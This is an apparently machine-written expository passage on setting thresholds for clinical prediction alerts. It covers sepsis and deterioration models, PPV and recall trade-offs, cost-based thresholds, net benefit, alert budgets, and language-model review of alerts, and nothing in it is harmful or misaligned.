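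*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the same version did worse as an interruptive alert in two county emergency departments in Houston. Of 7,183 encounters with an alert, 550 (7.6 percent) met the criteria for sepsis within the next six hours. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises PPV to 31 percent, but in half of those sepsis cases the alert came after onset. The published recall of 14.7 percent leaves out septic patients whose alert fell outside the six-hour window. With them included, the alert gave timely warning in about 10 percent of sepsis cases.

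In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with each site's threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The new version's PPV was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

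The 60 percent figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the alert would have caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. A threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity caught 82 percent of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11 percent, and would have flagged one encounter in five. PPV did not exceed 50 percent at any threshold, so a hospital that required a PPV of 90 percent would have had no sepsis alerts from this model.

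These figures count each patient once, but staff see repeated alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations at the Tufts Medicine hospitals. PPV was 14.5 percent per hospitalization. When they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, PPV was about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

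Alerts for deterioration in general have similar trouble. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions in the Yale New Haven Health System. An event was a transfer from the ward to intensive care, or a death on the ward, within 24 hours of the score. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up from vital signs without a computer, beat Epic's machine-learning Deterioration Index on both measures at the strict threshold. Another machine-learning model, eCARTv5, performed best of the six.

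| Alert and hospitals | PPV | Recall | Period in which an event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model 1, Michigan | 12% | 33% | Hospital stay |
| Epic sepsis model 1, Houston | 7.6% | 14.7% | 6 hours |
| Epic sepsis model 2, four health systems | 13–26% | 60% | Hospital stay |
| Epic sepsis model 2, Mass General Brigham | 11% | 82% | Hospital stay |
| Epic Deterioration Index, Yale (strict) | 14.5% | 24% | 24 hours |
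| NEWS of 7 or more, Yale | 19% | 32% | 24 hours |
| eCARTv5, Yale (strict) | 23% | 43% | 24 hours |

The rows define an event differently, so small differences between them mean little. Even the same model at the same threshold can give different results. At a score of 97, eCARTv5 had a PPV of 23 percent and recall of 43 percent at Yale, but a PPV of 14 percent and recall of 39 percent in the larger retrospective test in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

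### A high-precision alert in Wigan

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) put precision first at a hospital in Wigan, in the north of England. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a model meant to produce fewer false alarms than NEWS2, the revised version of NEWS that hospitals across England use. A NEWS2 score of 7 calls for an emergency response, which patients with a chronic problem such as fast breathing can trigger repeatedly without getting worse.

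The Wigan model updates a patient's risk as new vital signs and blood results arrive, and it accounts for trends over the previous 12 hours. It issues an amber alert at a score of 50 and a red alert at 80. A threshold of about 20 would have matched NEWS2 at 7, but the team rejected it because it would have produced too many alerts. They tested the model on 2,625 patients admitted between November 2024 and January 2025, then extended the period to September 2025, for a total of 11,048 patients.

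| | PPV, first three months | Recall, first three months | PPV, extended period | Recall, extended period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert | 60% | 14% | 39% | 12% |
| Amber alert | 45% | 20% | 29% | 17% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 16% | 38% | 11% | 32% |

In the first three months, the red alert was nearly four times as precise as NEWS2 but caught little more than a third as many cases. Joshi and colleagues call the recall "comparable" in their abstract, but their figures don't support that.

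They also describe performance over the extended period as consistent, although the red alert's PPV fell by a third. The share of patients who deteriorated dropped from 3.3 to 2.8 percent, but by the odds formula that alone would have lowered PPV only to about 56 percent. The first three months included only 86 events, so the 60 percent PPV was probably partly luck. The alert remained between three and four times as precise as NEWS2.

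Joshi and colleagues propose using their alerts alongside NEWS2, which would continue to catch a wider group. The amber alert would prompt closer monitoring and the red alert emergency treatment. If the recall figures are shares of events, staff who respond to both the red alert and NEWS2 would catch between 38 and 52 percent of events in the first three months. Roughly half or more would trigger neither. Adding the red alert does not remove any of the false alarms from NEWS2. It reduces the burden on staff only if they respond less urgently to a high NEWS2 score without a red alert, and then recall falls toward that of the red alert alone.

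Red alerts also tend to come late. Among alerts followed by an event, 82 percent of the red ones came within 24 hours of it, compared with 43 percent for NEWS2. Joshi and colleagues count this in the model's favor, since an alert four days early may have nothing to do with the event. It also means many red alerts concern patients who are already visibly ill. Local clinicians said the alerts matched their own sense of who was deteriorating. That helps them trust the model, but an alert adds little when they already think the patient is deteriorating.

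### Whether other care catches the rest

The usual defence of a strict deterioration alert is that nurses taking vital signs, doctors on rounds and families speaking up will catch most of the patients it misses. This is reasonable, but the more reliably these other safeguards detect deterioration, the less the alert adds.

Suppose ward staff, without any alert, recognize 24 of the 40 deteriorating patients in time and miss the other 16. The strict alert in the first table flags 9 of the 40. If it mainly finds the patients who look sickest, staff may already know about all 9, and the alert would catch none of the 16 they miss. If its catches are unrelated to what staff notice, about 4 of the 9 are new. The lenient alert flags 30 of the 40, so at least 6 must be patients staff would have missed. The number of cases an alert catches beyond usual care therefore depends on its overlap with what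 staff notice as well as on its recall, and low recall limits how many it can add.

In the Michigan data from 2018 and 2019, the first Epic model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases, had not received timely antibiotics. The alert fired in 6,971 hospitalizations, so clinicians would have had to evaluate roughly 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. At a PPV of 12 percent, they would have had to evaluate about eight to find one with sepsis.

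The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of when the model's scores became accurate. It used records for 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5 percent of whom had sepsis. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent with scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 53 percent, barely better than chance, with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as test orders and antibiotics.

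When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC dropped only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no decline when they used only scores from before culture or antibiotic orders. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for the sepsis definition on which they had trained the model. A doctor who orders a lactate test may already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's accuracy probably still comes from clinicians' own suspicion.

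Neither study can count the patients whom everyone missed, because the definition of sepsis that both used for their main results requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom no clinician suspected, and who received neither, is recorded as not having sepsis. Recall is therefore a share of the cases that clinicians eventually found, and this definition makes it look as if other care eventually catches every case.

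*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 36 studies that compared outcomes with and without sepsis alerts. In the six randomized trials, deaths were 15 percent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 39 percent lower to 17 percent higher. The 30 non-randomized studies showed a 31 percent reduction, but many of them compared periods before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and other aspects of care may have changed too. Across all the studies, the estimated reduction was about 30 percent in emergency departments and on wards but only 10 percent in intensive care, where it could have been chance. That fits the idea that alerts add least where staff already watch patients closely. Most of the systems used fixed rules, and the analysis did not compare strict thresholds with lenient ones, so it does not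 show which is better.

### Rules as a safety net

A team can also build the safety net into the alert. Li, Iscoe and colleagues did this for an alert that identifies emergency patients with opioid use disorder, so that doctors can offer them buprenorphine, a medication that reduces illicit opioid use and deaths. Staff had limited time to review alerts, so the team chose a threshold that favored specificity and PPV over recall (*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, 2026).

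To test the model, physicians reviewed the charts of 103 patients it had flagged and 114 it had not, without knowing which were which. They confirmed the disorder in 92 of the flagged patients, a PPV of 89 percent, and found it in 5 of the others. In this sample, the model caught 92 of 97 cases, or 95 percent. But about half the patients in the sample had been flagged, while in the emergency departments the model flagged 3.3 percent.

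Out of 1,000 real encounters, the model would flag about 33, of which 29 would be correct. If 5 in 114 of the other 967 patients have the disorder, it would miss about 42, so recall is around 40 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 24 to 64 percent, because the estimate of missed cases rests on five charts.

The safety net is a set of rules that trigger the same alert whatever the model predicts. The rules fire if the patient's complaint suggests opioid use, if an ambulance crew gave naloxone (which reverses an overdose), or if a nurse records a high score for withdrawal symptoms. They can catch a patient in an acute crisis whose records are sparse, but they will not catch someone with the disorder who comes in with a broken wrist.

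The model is also likely to miss such a patient. Li and colleagues trained it on patients with more than 250 diagnosis codes for the disorder in their records, and they note that it may miss people who have had little contact with the health system. The 40 percent is for the model alone. To find out how many of the other 60 percent the rules catch, the team would have to review the charts of patients who triggered neither the model nor the rules.

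### When clinicians take silence as reassurance

Other care is a weaker safeguard if clinicians relax when no alert fires. Edelson and colleagues warn that a score that fails to recognize deterioration may give staff a false sense of security. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested a similar risk in a simulation where 120 students in the last two years of medical school prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescription that the students were supposed to leave out.

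| | Share of dangerous prescriptions that students missed |
|---|---|
| No alert system | 49.1% |
| Alert fired on the dangerous prescription | 8.3% |
| Alert stayed silent on it and fired on a safe drug instead | 77.8% |

Students with the silent alert did much worse than those who knew they had no help, even though the researchers had told them to check every alert against a drug reference. Silence may not be the only reason, since the false alert on a safe drug could have distracted them or convinced them that they had already found the problem.

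If the figures carried over to other alerts, an alert with a recall below about 41 percent would cause more errors when it did not fire than it prevented when it did. With a recall of 14 percent, like that of the red alert in Wigan, the share of missed cases would rise from 49 to 68 percent. The effect on a real ward is probably smaller, because clinicians do not expect an alert for every patient in trouble. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, for example, the students with the miss-prone alarm kept watching the gauge themselves.

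Clinicians therefore need to know how often an alert misses cases. The NPV doesn't measure this; it measures how often silence is right. In the Houston emergency departments it was 97.7 percent, but an alert that the researchers fired at random scored 98 percent, because few patients had sepsis. In the table of 1,000 patients, silence from the strict deterioration alert lowers the risk from 4 percent to 3.1 percent. Silence from the lenient alert lowers it to 1.2 percent, which could reasonably influence a doctor. A hospital that installs a strict alert should explain, on the screen and in training, that its silence is less reassuring than a lenient alert's.

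Many hospitals limit repeated alerts by suppressing further ones for some hours after the first, which can also lead to missed cases. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour suppression period on the second Epic model, its hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts were suppressing later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

A silent stability alert carries less risk. If a doctor takes the silence to mean that a test is worthwhile, the patient may have an unnecessary blood draw, but that draw would have happened without the alert.

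### Switching the alert off

Some hospitals have decided that the harm from an alert's false alarms outweighed the benefit of the cases it caught. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. Accuracy may not have been the only problem, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward without staff to spare.

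Valley Children's Healthcare, in California, cut its alerts by more than half over two years and disabled those from its pediatric early warning system, which were meant to flag deteriorating children, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026). Staff had been identifying these children before the system did, and the alerts often interrupted them at stressful moments. The hospital reports "no evidence of delayed escalation" since the change.

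This observation makes it unlikely that staff had been relying heavily on the alerts, since someone would probably have noticed a large rise in late transfers to intensive care. It also agrees with the Michigan finding that many alerts reach clinicians who are already acting.

The article on Valley Children's gives no count of delayed escalations before or after the hospital switched off the alerts, and no comparison with a similar hospital. Dangerous delays are rare, so a moderate increase is easy to miss. Suppose a hospital has 10 in a typical year, and switching off the alerts raises the expected number to 14. It would have about an 18 percent chance of counting 10 or fewer the next year. Valley Children's also redesigned many other alerts in the same period, which could have made staff more attentive and hidden a small increase in delays.

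A hospital that turns off its alerts could learn more by keeping the score running in the background. Clinicians could then review the patients whose scores crossed the old threshold hours before anyone acted, and judge whether an earlier response would have helped. Turning off the alerts on randomly chosen wards first would also separate their effect from that of other changes.

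## Setting the threshold by costs or by an alert budget

Hospitals that switched an alert off judged, in effect, that its interruptions did more harm than its correct warnings did good. A team can make the same comparison before launch and use it to set the threshold. It has to estimate the benefit of a correct alert, the harm of a wrong one and the burden of an interruption, or at least agree on how many interruptions staff will accept.

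### The cost-based threshold

Suppose a calibrated model gives a probability p that an alert would be right. Let B be the benefit of a right alert, H the harm of a wrong one and C the cost of interrupting the clinician, all in the same unit. The interruption costs C whether or not the alert is right, so the alert is worth showing when

p × B > (1 − p) × H + C

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

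p > (H + C) / (B + H)

If C is close to zero, only the ratio of H to B matters. A cut-off of 0.90 then implies that the harm from a wrong alert is nine times the benefit of a correct one.

| Harm of a wrong alert, relative to the benefit of a right one | Threshold if interruptions cost nothing | Threshold if an interruption costs a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 5% | 14% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 28% |
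| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 82% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% |

The top row could describe a deterioration alert, where a wrong alert leads to a short check and a right one may allow earlier treatment. Including the interruption cost nearly triples the threshold in that row but barely changes it in the bottom row. If the interruption cost equals the value of a right alert, the threshold reaches 100 percent and the alert should never fire.

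For a stability alert, H is the hard number to estimate because it is an average over many harmless errors and a few serious ones. Suppose that one hidden change in 50 delays a treatment, and that clinicians would accept 200 needless blood draws to prevent one such delay. Then H is 4 draws and the threshold is 80 percent. If one change in 20 delays treatment, H is 10 draws and the threshold is 91 percent. A 90 percent cut-off is therefore defensible under some plausible assumptions and too strict under others. It would be too lenient for a patient who may be bleeding, because a hidden change is more dangerous for that patient.

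An ignored alert brings neither benefit nor harm, but it still interrupts the clinician. If clinicians follow the same share a of correct and false alerts, the threshold becomes (H + C/a) / (B + H). In the top row of the table, halving that share from 100 to 50 percent would raise the threshold from 14 to 24 percent.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used benefits and risks to derive two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision. A stability alert works at the lower threshold, because it is meant to identify when a changed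 result is too unlikely to justify the draw. A 0.90 cut-off sets that threshold at a 10 percent chance of change.

The same reasoning applies to the alert itself. Suppose 80 percent of repeat results are stable. A doctor willing to skip the test when the probability of a stable result is 75 percent should already be skipping it. If the doctor would skip it only at 85 percent, an alert that raises the probability to 93 percent changes the decision.

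### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to score a whole model by the consequences of its errors, using only the data on which researchers test it. The score is called net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

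The formula is the number of right alerts minus w times the number of wrong alerts, all divided by the number of cases. Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, so a threshold of 0.90 makes w 0.90/0.10, or 9.

For the earlier example of 1,000 repeat orders, with 560 right alerts and 40 wrong ones, net benefit at a threshold of 0.90 is (560 − 40 × 9) / 1,000, or 0.20, the same as for 200 right alerts and no wrong ones. Firing on every order would give (800 − 200 × 9) / 1,000, or −1.0, and never firing gives zero. If a wrong alert did four times as much harm as a right alert does good, instead of nine, the model's net benefit would be 0.40 and that of firing on every order would be zero.

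A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so readers who weigh the harms differently can each look up the net benefit at their own threshold. The standard formula has no separate term for the interruption. A designer can account for it by setting w to (H + C) / (B − C), because the interruption adds C to the harm of a wrong alert and subtracts C from the benefit of a correct one.

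### When a PPV target agrees with the cost rule

A PPV target and a cost-based threshold agree when every alert has the same chance of being right, as with a rule that fires on a single yes-or-no finding. With a model, that chance varies from alert to alert. PPV is the average over all alerts, while a cost-based threshold applies to each alert separately.

This matters most for a team that takes its PPV target from the ratio of harms. If one wrong alert does as much harm as nine right alerts do good, an alert with a PPV of exactly 90 percent has a net benefit of zero. A team that lowers the threshold until PPV drops to 90 percent therefore keeps adding alerts until the harm from the wrong ones cancels the whole benefit of the right ones.

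In the earlier example with three groups of repeat orders, requiring an average PPV of 90 percent allowed 783 alerts, about 705 right and 78 wrong. If a wrong alert does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the harm and benefit of these alerts almost exactly cancel. Requiring a probability of at least 0.90 for each alert allowed 500, of which 485 were right and 15 wrong, for a net benefit equal to that of 350 right alerts. The larger set adds 220 right alerts and 63 wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong alert does less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

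For a given model and group of patients, the cost-based threshold produces a particular PPV (97 percent in that example). That PPV changes when the model improves or the patients differ, even if the harms stay the same. A team with a well-calibrated model should therefore set a fixed probability threshold for alerts and report the resulting PPV.

### A question or a psychiatric assessment

Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, report enough counts to test a threshold against different costs. For patients already being treated for self-harm in an emergency department, their model predicts whether the record documents an earlier episode, because previous self-harm is the strongest single predictor of suicide. They built it from 26,554 attendances in 15 European countries and chose a cut-off of 0.08 using a measure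 that gives recall more weight than precision. On 5,311 held-out attendances, recall was 80.8 percent and PPV was 25.6 percent.

Whether that PPV is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. If the clinician asks one extra question, which takes about 30 seconds, three wrong flags in four waste little time, though an unwarranted question about self-harm can still intrude on privacy or strain the relationship. If each flag triggered a formal psychiatric consultation, about three-quarters of the consultations would go to patients with no documented history, and psychiatric staff are scarce. Giustini and colleagues therefore recommend asking a question first and treat the cut-off as a local decision.

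The table below applies three cost ratios to their published counts. Net benefit is per 1,000 patients, and the ratios are illustrative.

| Cut-off | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV | Wrong flag costs 1/19 of a right flag's benefit | Wrong flag costs 1/4 | Wrong flag costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 725 | 4,586 | 14% | 91 | −79 | −727 |
| 0.05 | 687 | 2,843 | 19% | 101 | −4 | −406 |
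| 0.10 | 586 | 1,706 | 26% | 93 | 30 | −211 |
| 0.20 | 471 | 1,007 | 32% | 79 | 41 | −101 |
| 0.30 | 283 | 379 | 43% | 50 | 35 | −18 |
| 0.40 | 126 | 91 | 58% | 23 | 19 | 7 |

When a wrong flag does very little harm, asking every patient works nearly as well as using the model, so a hospital might reasonably skip the software. When a wrong flag does as much harm as a right one does good, a cut-off with a PPV of 26 percent causes substantial net harm, and only the strictest cut-off shown has a net benefit.

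The middle cost ratio implies a threshold of 20 percent. Of the 495 patients who scored from 0.10 up to 0.15, only 57 (12 percent) had a documented history, so flagging them lowers net benefit. The overall PPV at a cut-off of 0.10 is still 26 percent because it includes patients with higher scores, who more often had a documented history.

These numbers have two limitations. Giustini and colleagues counted a record as negative if nobody had recorded whether the patient had self-harmed before, and such records make up 78 percent of the negatives. Some of the apparent false positives were therefore probably correct, which would favor looser cut-offs. The model's calibration also varied by country. It underestimated the chance of a documented history in Spain, where 41.5 percent of patients had one, and slightly overestimated it in Sweden, where 3 percent did. A cost-based threshold relies on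 a score of 0.20 meaning a 20 percent chance, so each country would need to recalibrate the model before using such a threshold.

### Alert budgets

Clinicians who cannot agree on the harm of a wrong alert may still agree on how many alerts they can handle. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that an intensive-care team set this number before anyone trains the model. Their planned alert would fire when a patient's measurements suggest a higher risk than the clinicians' notes do.

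Martin-Loeches and Cai illustrate the arithmetic with a 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day, which gives 120 scores a day. If 5 percent of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. At a PPV of 20 percent, roughly five of the six need no action. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, the alert can fire on no more than 1.7 percent of scores and needs a PPV of at least 33 percent. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these values are examples, and that the right ones depend on staffing, workload, the severity of the event and whether the alert interrupts anyone.

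A budget also limits recall. Suppose 2.8 percent of the 120 daily scorings are positive, the same share as in the hourly intensive-care model described earlier. That gives about 3.4 positives a day. Two alerts a day with a PPV of 33 percent would catch about 20 percent of them, and two that were always right would catch about 60 percent. The hourly model fired on 3 percent of scorings. At that rate, hourly scoring in a 20-bed unit would produce about 14 alerts a day.

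The number of alerts will vary from day to day even with a well-chosen threshold. If alerts average two a day and arrive independently, staff will get five or more on about one day in 19. A strict daily quota would prevent this only by withholding an alert from the third-sickest patient on a bad day, so it is safer to treat the budget as an average.

Every alert budget implies a judgment about how harmful an interruption is. Suppose the benefit of a correct deterioration alert equals the harm of 20 unneeded checks. If the interruption itself did no harm, the threshold would be 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the budget raises the threshold to 25 percent, the unit is treating each interruption as being as harmful as 0.25 × 21 − 1, or about four, unneeded checks. Staff who think that figure is far too high should raise the budget.

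An alert budget is useful for comparing ways of triggering an alert. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, tested alerts for low blood pressure during surgery, with thresholds chosen to allow 0.25 false alerts per hour in validation data. When a single high score could trigger an alert, one model had a precision of 9.7 percent and a recall of 13.4 percent. Requiring two high scores in a row, five minutes apart, raised precision to 14.3 percent and recall to 16.3 percent, probably because ignoring brief spikes allowed a lower threshold within the same budget. The comparison is a little uneven, because on the test patients the two-score rule produced 0.23 false alerts per hour and the single-score rule 0.16. Both rules missed more than four-fifths of the episodes. Zhao also notes that a budget cannot replace a net-benefit analysis, because it does not account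 for the relative harms of missed and unnecessary warnings.

### One budget for several alerts

Most hospitals run many alerts at once, and limits that seem reasonable for each alert can add up to too many alarms. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, simulated this at a cancer center in Toronto. Their models predict, before each treatment, whether any of nine symptoms will worsen by three or more points on a 10-point scale within 30 days. The oncologists on the team thought alarms before 10 percent of treatments would be manageable.

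When each symptom had its own 10 percent limit, at least one alarm came before 35.7 percent of treatments. Nausea alarms fired at a predicted risk of 22.9 percent or more. Their recall was 34.5 percent and their PPV was 28.5 percent, against a base rate of 9.2 percent.

Yuan and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the total alarm rate to 10 percent. The first gave each of the nine symptoms an equal share, or alarms before 1.11 percent of treatments. PPV rose but recall fell, and recall for nausea could not have exceeded about 12 percent even if every alarm had been correct. The second applied a single risk threshold of 41 percent to all of them. PPV rose for seven symptoms, but there were no alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often.

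A common threshold is sensible only if the harm of a wrong alarm relative to the benefit of a right one is the same for every symptom. By the cost rule, a threshold of 41 percent implies that a wrong alarm does about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That ratio is hard to justify for nausea, which doctors already try to prevent with drugs chosen by the type of chemotherapy. The common threshold also did not suit depression, for which the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one only at thresholds between 23 and 30 percent. It would be better to divide the budget by estimating the harms and benefits for each symptom, ranking all possible alarms by expected net benefit and showing the highest ones.

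### Limited staff and imperfect compliance

An alert about a deteriorating patient helps only if someone has time to respond. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a sepsis alert that monitored 590,736 patients. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The difference is adjusted for differences between patients, but response times were not randomized.

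Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, show mathematically that a fixed PPV or recall target is generally not the best choice when staff time is limited and clinicians follow only some alerts. In their example, 100 people have risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10 percent chance of seeking help, or 60 percent if flagged. When more people seek help than staff can see, staff choose among them at random. The table gives the expected number of true cases that staff see.

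| People flagged | PPV of the flags | People seeking help | True cases seen, 10 places | True cases seen, 20 places | True cases seen, 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 90% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 85% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 80% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60 | 70% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

A 90 percent PPV target would flag 20 people. With 10 or 20 places, that is within 2 percent of the best result. With 40 places, half stay empty and staff see 14 true cases instead of 26. Flagging too few people also lets low-risk people who come forward on their own fill more of the places. Flagging too many is also a problem, because people at lower risk take places from those at higher risk.

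Chan and colleagues then simulated a sepsis alert with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check 10 to 100 of them. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20 or 40 percent of patients caught up to 40 percent fewer sepsis cases in time than the best threshold. When few checks were available, the best threshold for Epic's second sepsis model flagged only the top 8 percent. The simulation assumed that the assistant would check 10 percent of unflagged patients and 60 percent of flagged ones. These figures were a clinical collaborator's estimates, not measurements, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

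The simulation also supports choosing a model by its performance in the range a hospital will use. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 caught up to 22.8 percent more cases than Epic's model, which had an AUROC of 0.826.

This argument for a strict threshold is weak for stability alerts, because cancelling a blood count takes no extra staff and frees some time for the person who would have drawn the blood. The only scarce resource is the ordering doctor's attention.

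### Quieter display for middling scores

If the assistant in the simulation starts with the highest-risk patients and works down the list, low-risk patients no longer displace high-risk ones, so the list can be longer. In the extreme case where staff always see the highest-scoring patients first, the best policy can be to flag everyone. Chan and colleagues also extend their method to alerts of two intensities, such as a phone call and a text reminder, each with its own threshold.

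The cost rule gives a similar result for pop-ups and passive lists. Suppose the benefit of acting on a correct deterioration alert equals the burden of 20 unneeded checks, and acting on a wrong one leads to one unneeded check. Suppose also that each pop-up takes as much attention as two unneeded checks, and each list entry as much as 0.02. Finally, suppose clinicians act on 42 percent of pop-ups and 4 percent of list entries, the rates at which they chose to assess patients in the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial. With these numbers, the software should show nothing below a 7 percent risk, a list entry between 7 and 30 percent, and a pop-up above 30 percent.

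The middle tier adds little if clinicians rarely read the list. Listing ten patients with a 20 percent risk does about as much good as avoiding one unneeded check. If a nurse were assigned to review the list and acted on 30 percent of its entries, the benefit would be about nine times as large, before subtracting the nurse's time. A hospital that moves middling scores to a passive display therefore needs to decide who will review it.

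Martin-Loeches and Cai would save visible prompts for rapid changes, persistent mismatches, and set moments such as shift handovers. Their design also withholds an alert when the model's uncertainty is too wide. They want hospitals to count how often this happens and how many events occur in those cases, because otherwise a system could raise its PPV by withholding alerts for difficult patients without anyone seeing the missed cases.

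### Grouping repeated alerts into episodes

Software that scores a patient every hour can send many alerts about one problem. Suppressing alerts for a fixed period after an alert, called a cooldown, can hide later ones that matter more, so some designers instead group alerts into episodes, which makes suppression depend on the patient's condition.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, describe ICUGuardian, a system of five cooperating language-model programs that reviews intensive-care records every hour. The programs keep a shared record of the patient's condition, treatments and earlier alerts. Fixed rules block a proposed alert about a possible treatment if the patient is already receiving it. They also block repeat alerts about an unresolved problem unless new evidence shows that the patient has got worse. If the problem resolves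 and returns, the system can alert again.

Yang and colleagues replayed 100 past intensive-care stays and compared ICUGuardian with other methods. The figures below are for 175 events defined by standard criteria for organ failure, sepsis and kidney injury.

| Method | Recall | Alerts per event detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule | 84.6% | 45.3 | 2% |
| Same rule with a 12-hour cooldown | 69.7% | 5.9 | 17% |
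| Language model working alone | 13.1% | about 10 | 10% |
| ICUGuardian | 71.4% | 2.6 | 39% |

The cooldown cut alerts per detected event by almost nine-tenths but lowered recall by 15 points. ICUGuardian had about the same recall as the rule with a cooldown, with fewer than half as many alerts per event. Grouping is only part of the reason, since ICUGuardian also plans its monitoring and tracks each patient's condition, and removing any one of the three made the results substantially worse. In a separate test on 61 treatment starts, such as putting a patient on a ventilator, ICUGuardian missed 13, only one of them because of repeat suppression.

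Even so, the system would exceed a tight alert budget. Across all the tests it issued 824 alerts over 317.5 patient-days, or about 52 a day for a 20-bed unit. Yang and colleagues chose stays that were more likely to contain events, so an ordinary unit would probably see fewer alerts and a smaller share of correct ones.

### A second check by a language model

A hospital could also set a low threshold on a first model so that it catches most cases, then have a language model review each alert before anyone sees it. If the reviewer passes a share s of the correct alerts and a share q of the false ones, it multiplies the odds that an alert is correct, PPV/(1 − PPV), by s/q and multiplies recall by s.

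In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, the lenient deterioration alert fired 150 times and caught 30 of 40 cases. The pass rates below are invented.

| | No review | Reviewer passes 90% of right and 25% of wrong alerts | Reviewer passes 60% of right and 1.7% of wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Wrong alerts | 120 | 30 | 2 |
| PPV | 20% | 47% | 90% |
| Recall | 75% | 68% | 45% |

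The last column has the same PPV as the strict alert in that earlier table and almost twice that alert's 23 percent recall. For this, the reviewer would have to reject 118 of 120 wrong alerts while keeping more than half of the right ones. That is plausible only if the reviewer uses information that the first model lacks, such as the doctors' notes, because a reviewer given the same numbers will tend to make the same mistakes.

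The closest evidence comes from ICUGuardian, although it works in the opposite order: language models propose alerts and fixed rules block some of them. A language model working alone, with the same records and general tools but no maintained history of the patient, found only 13 percent of the organ-failure, sepsis and kidney events. Finding events is harder than judging another model's alerts, but the result suggests that a reviewer without the patient's history could reject many correct alerts. ICUGuardian itself could also be too conservative. In 7 of the 13 treatment starts it missed, it had recorded the abnormality but classified the criteria for treatment as not yet met.

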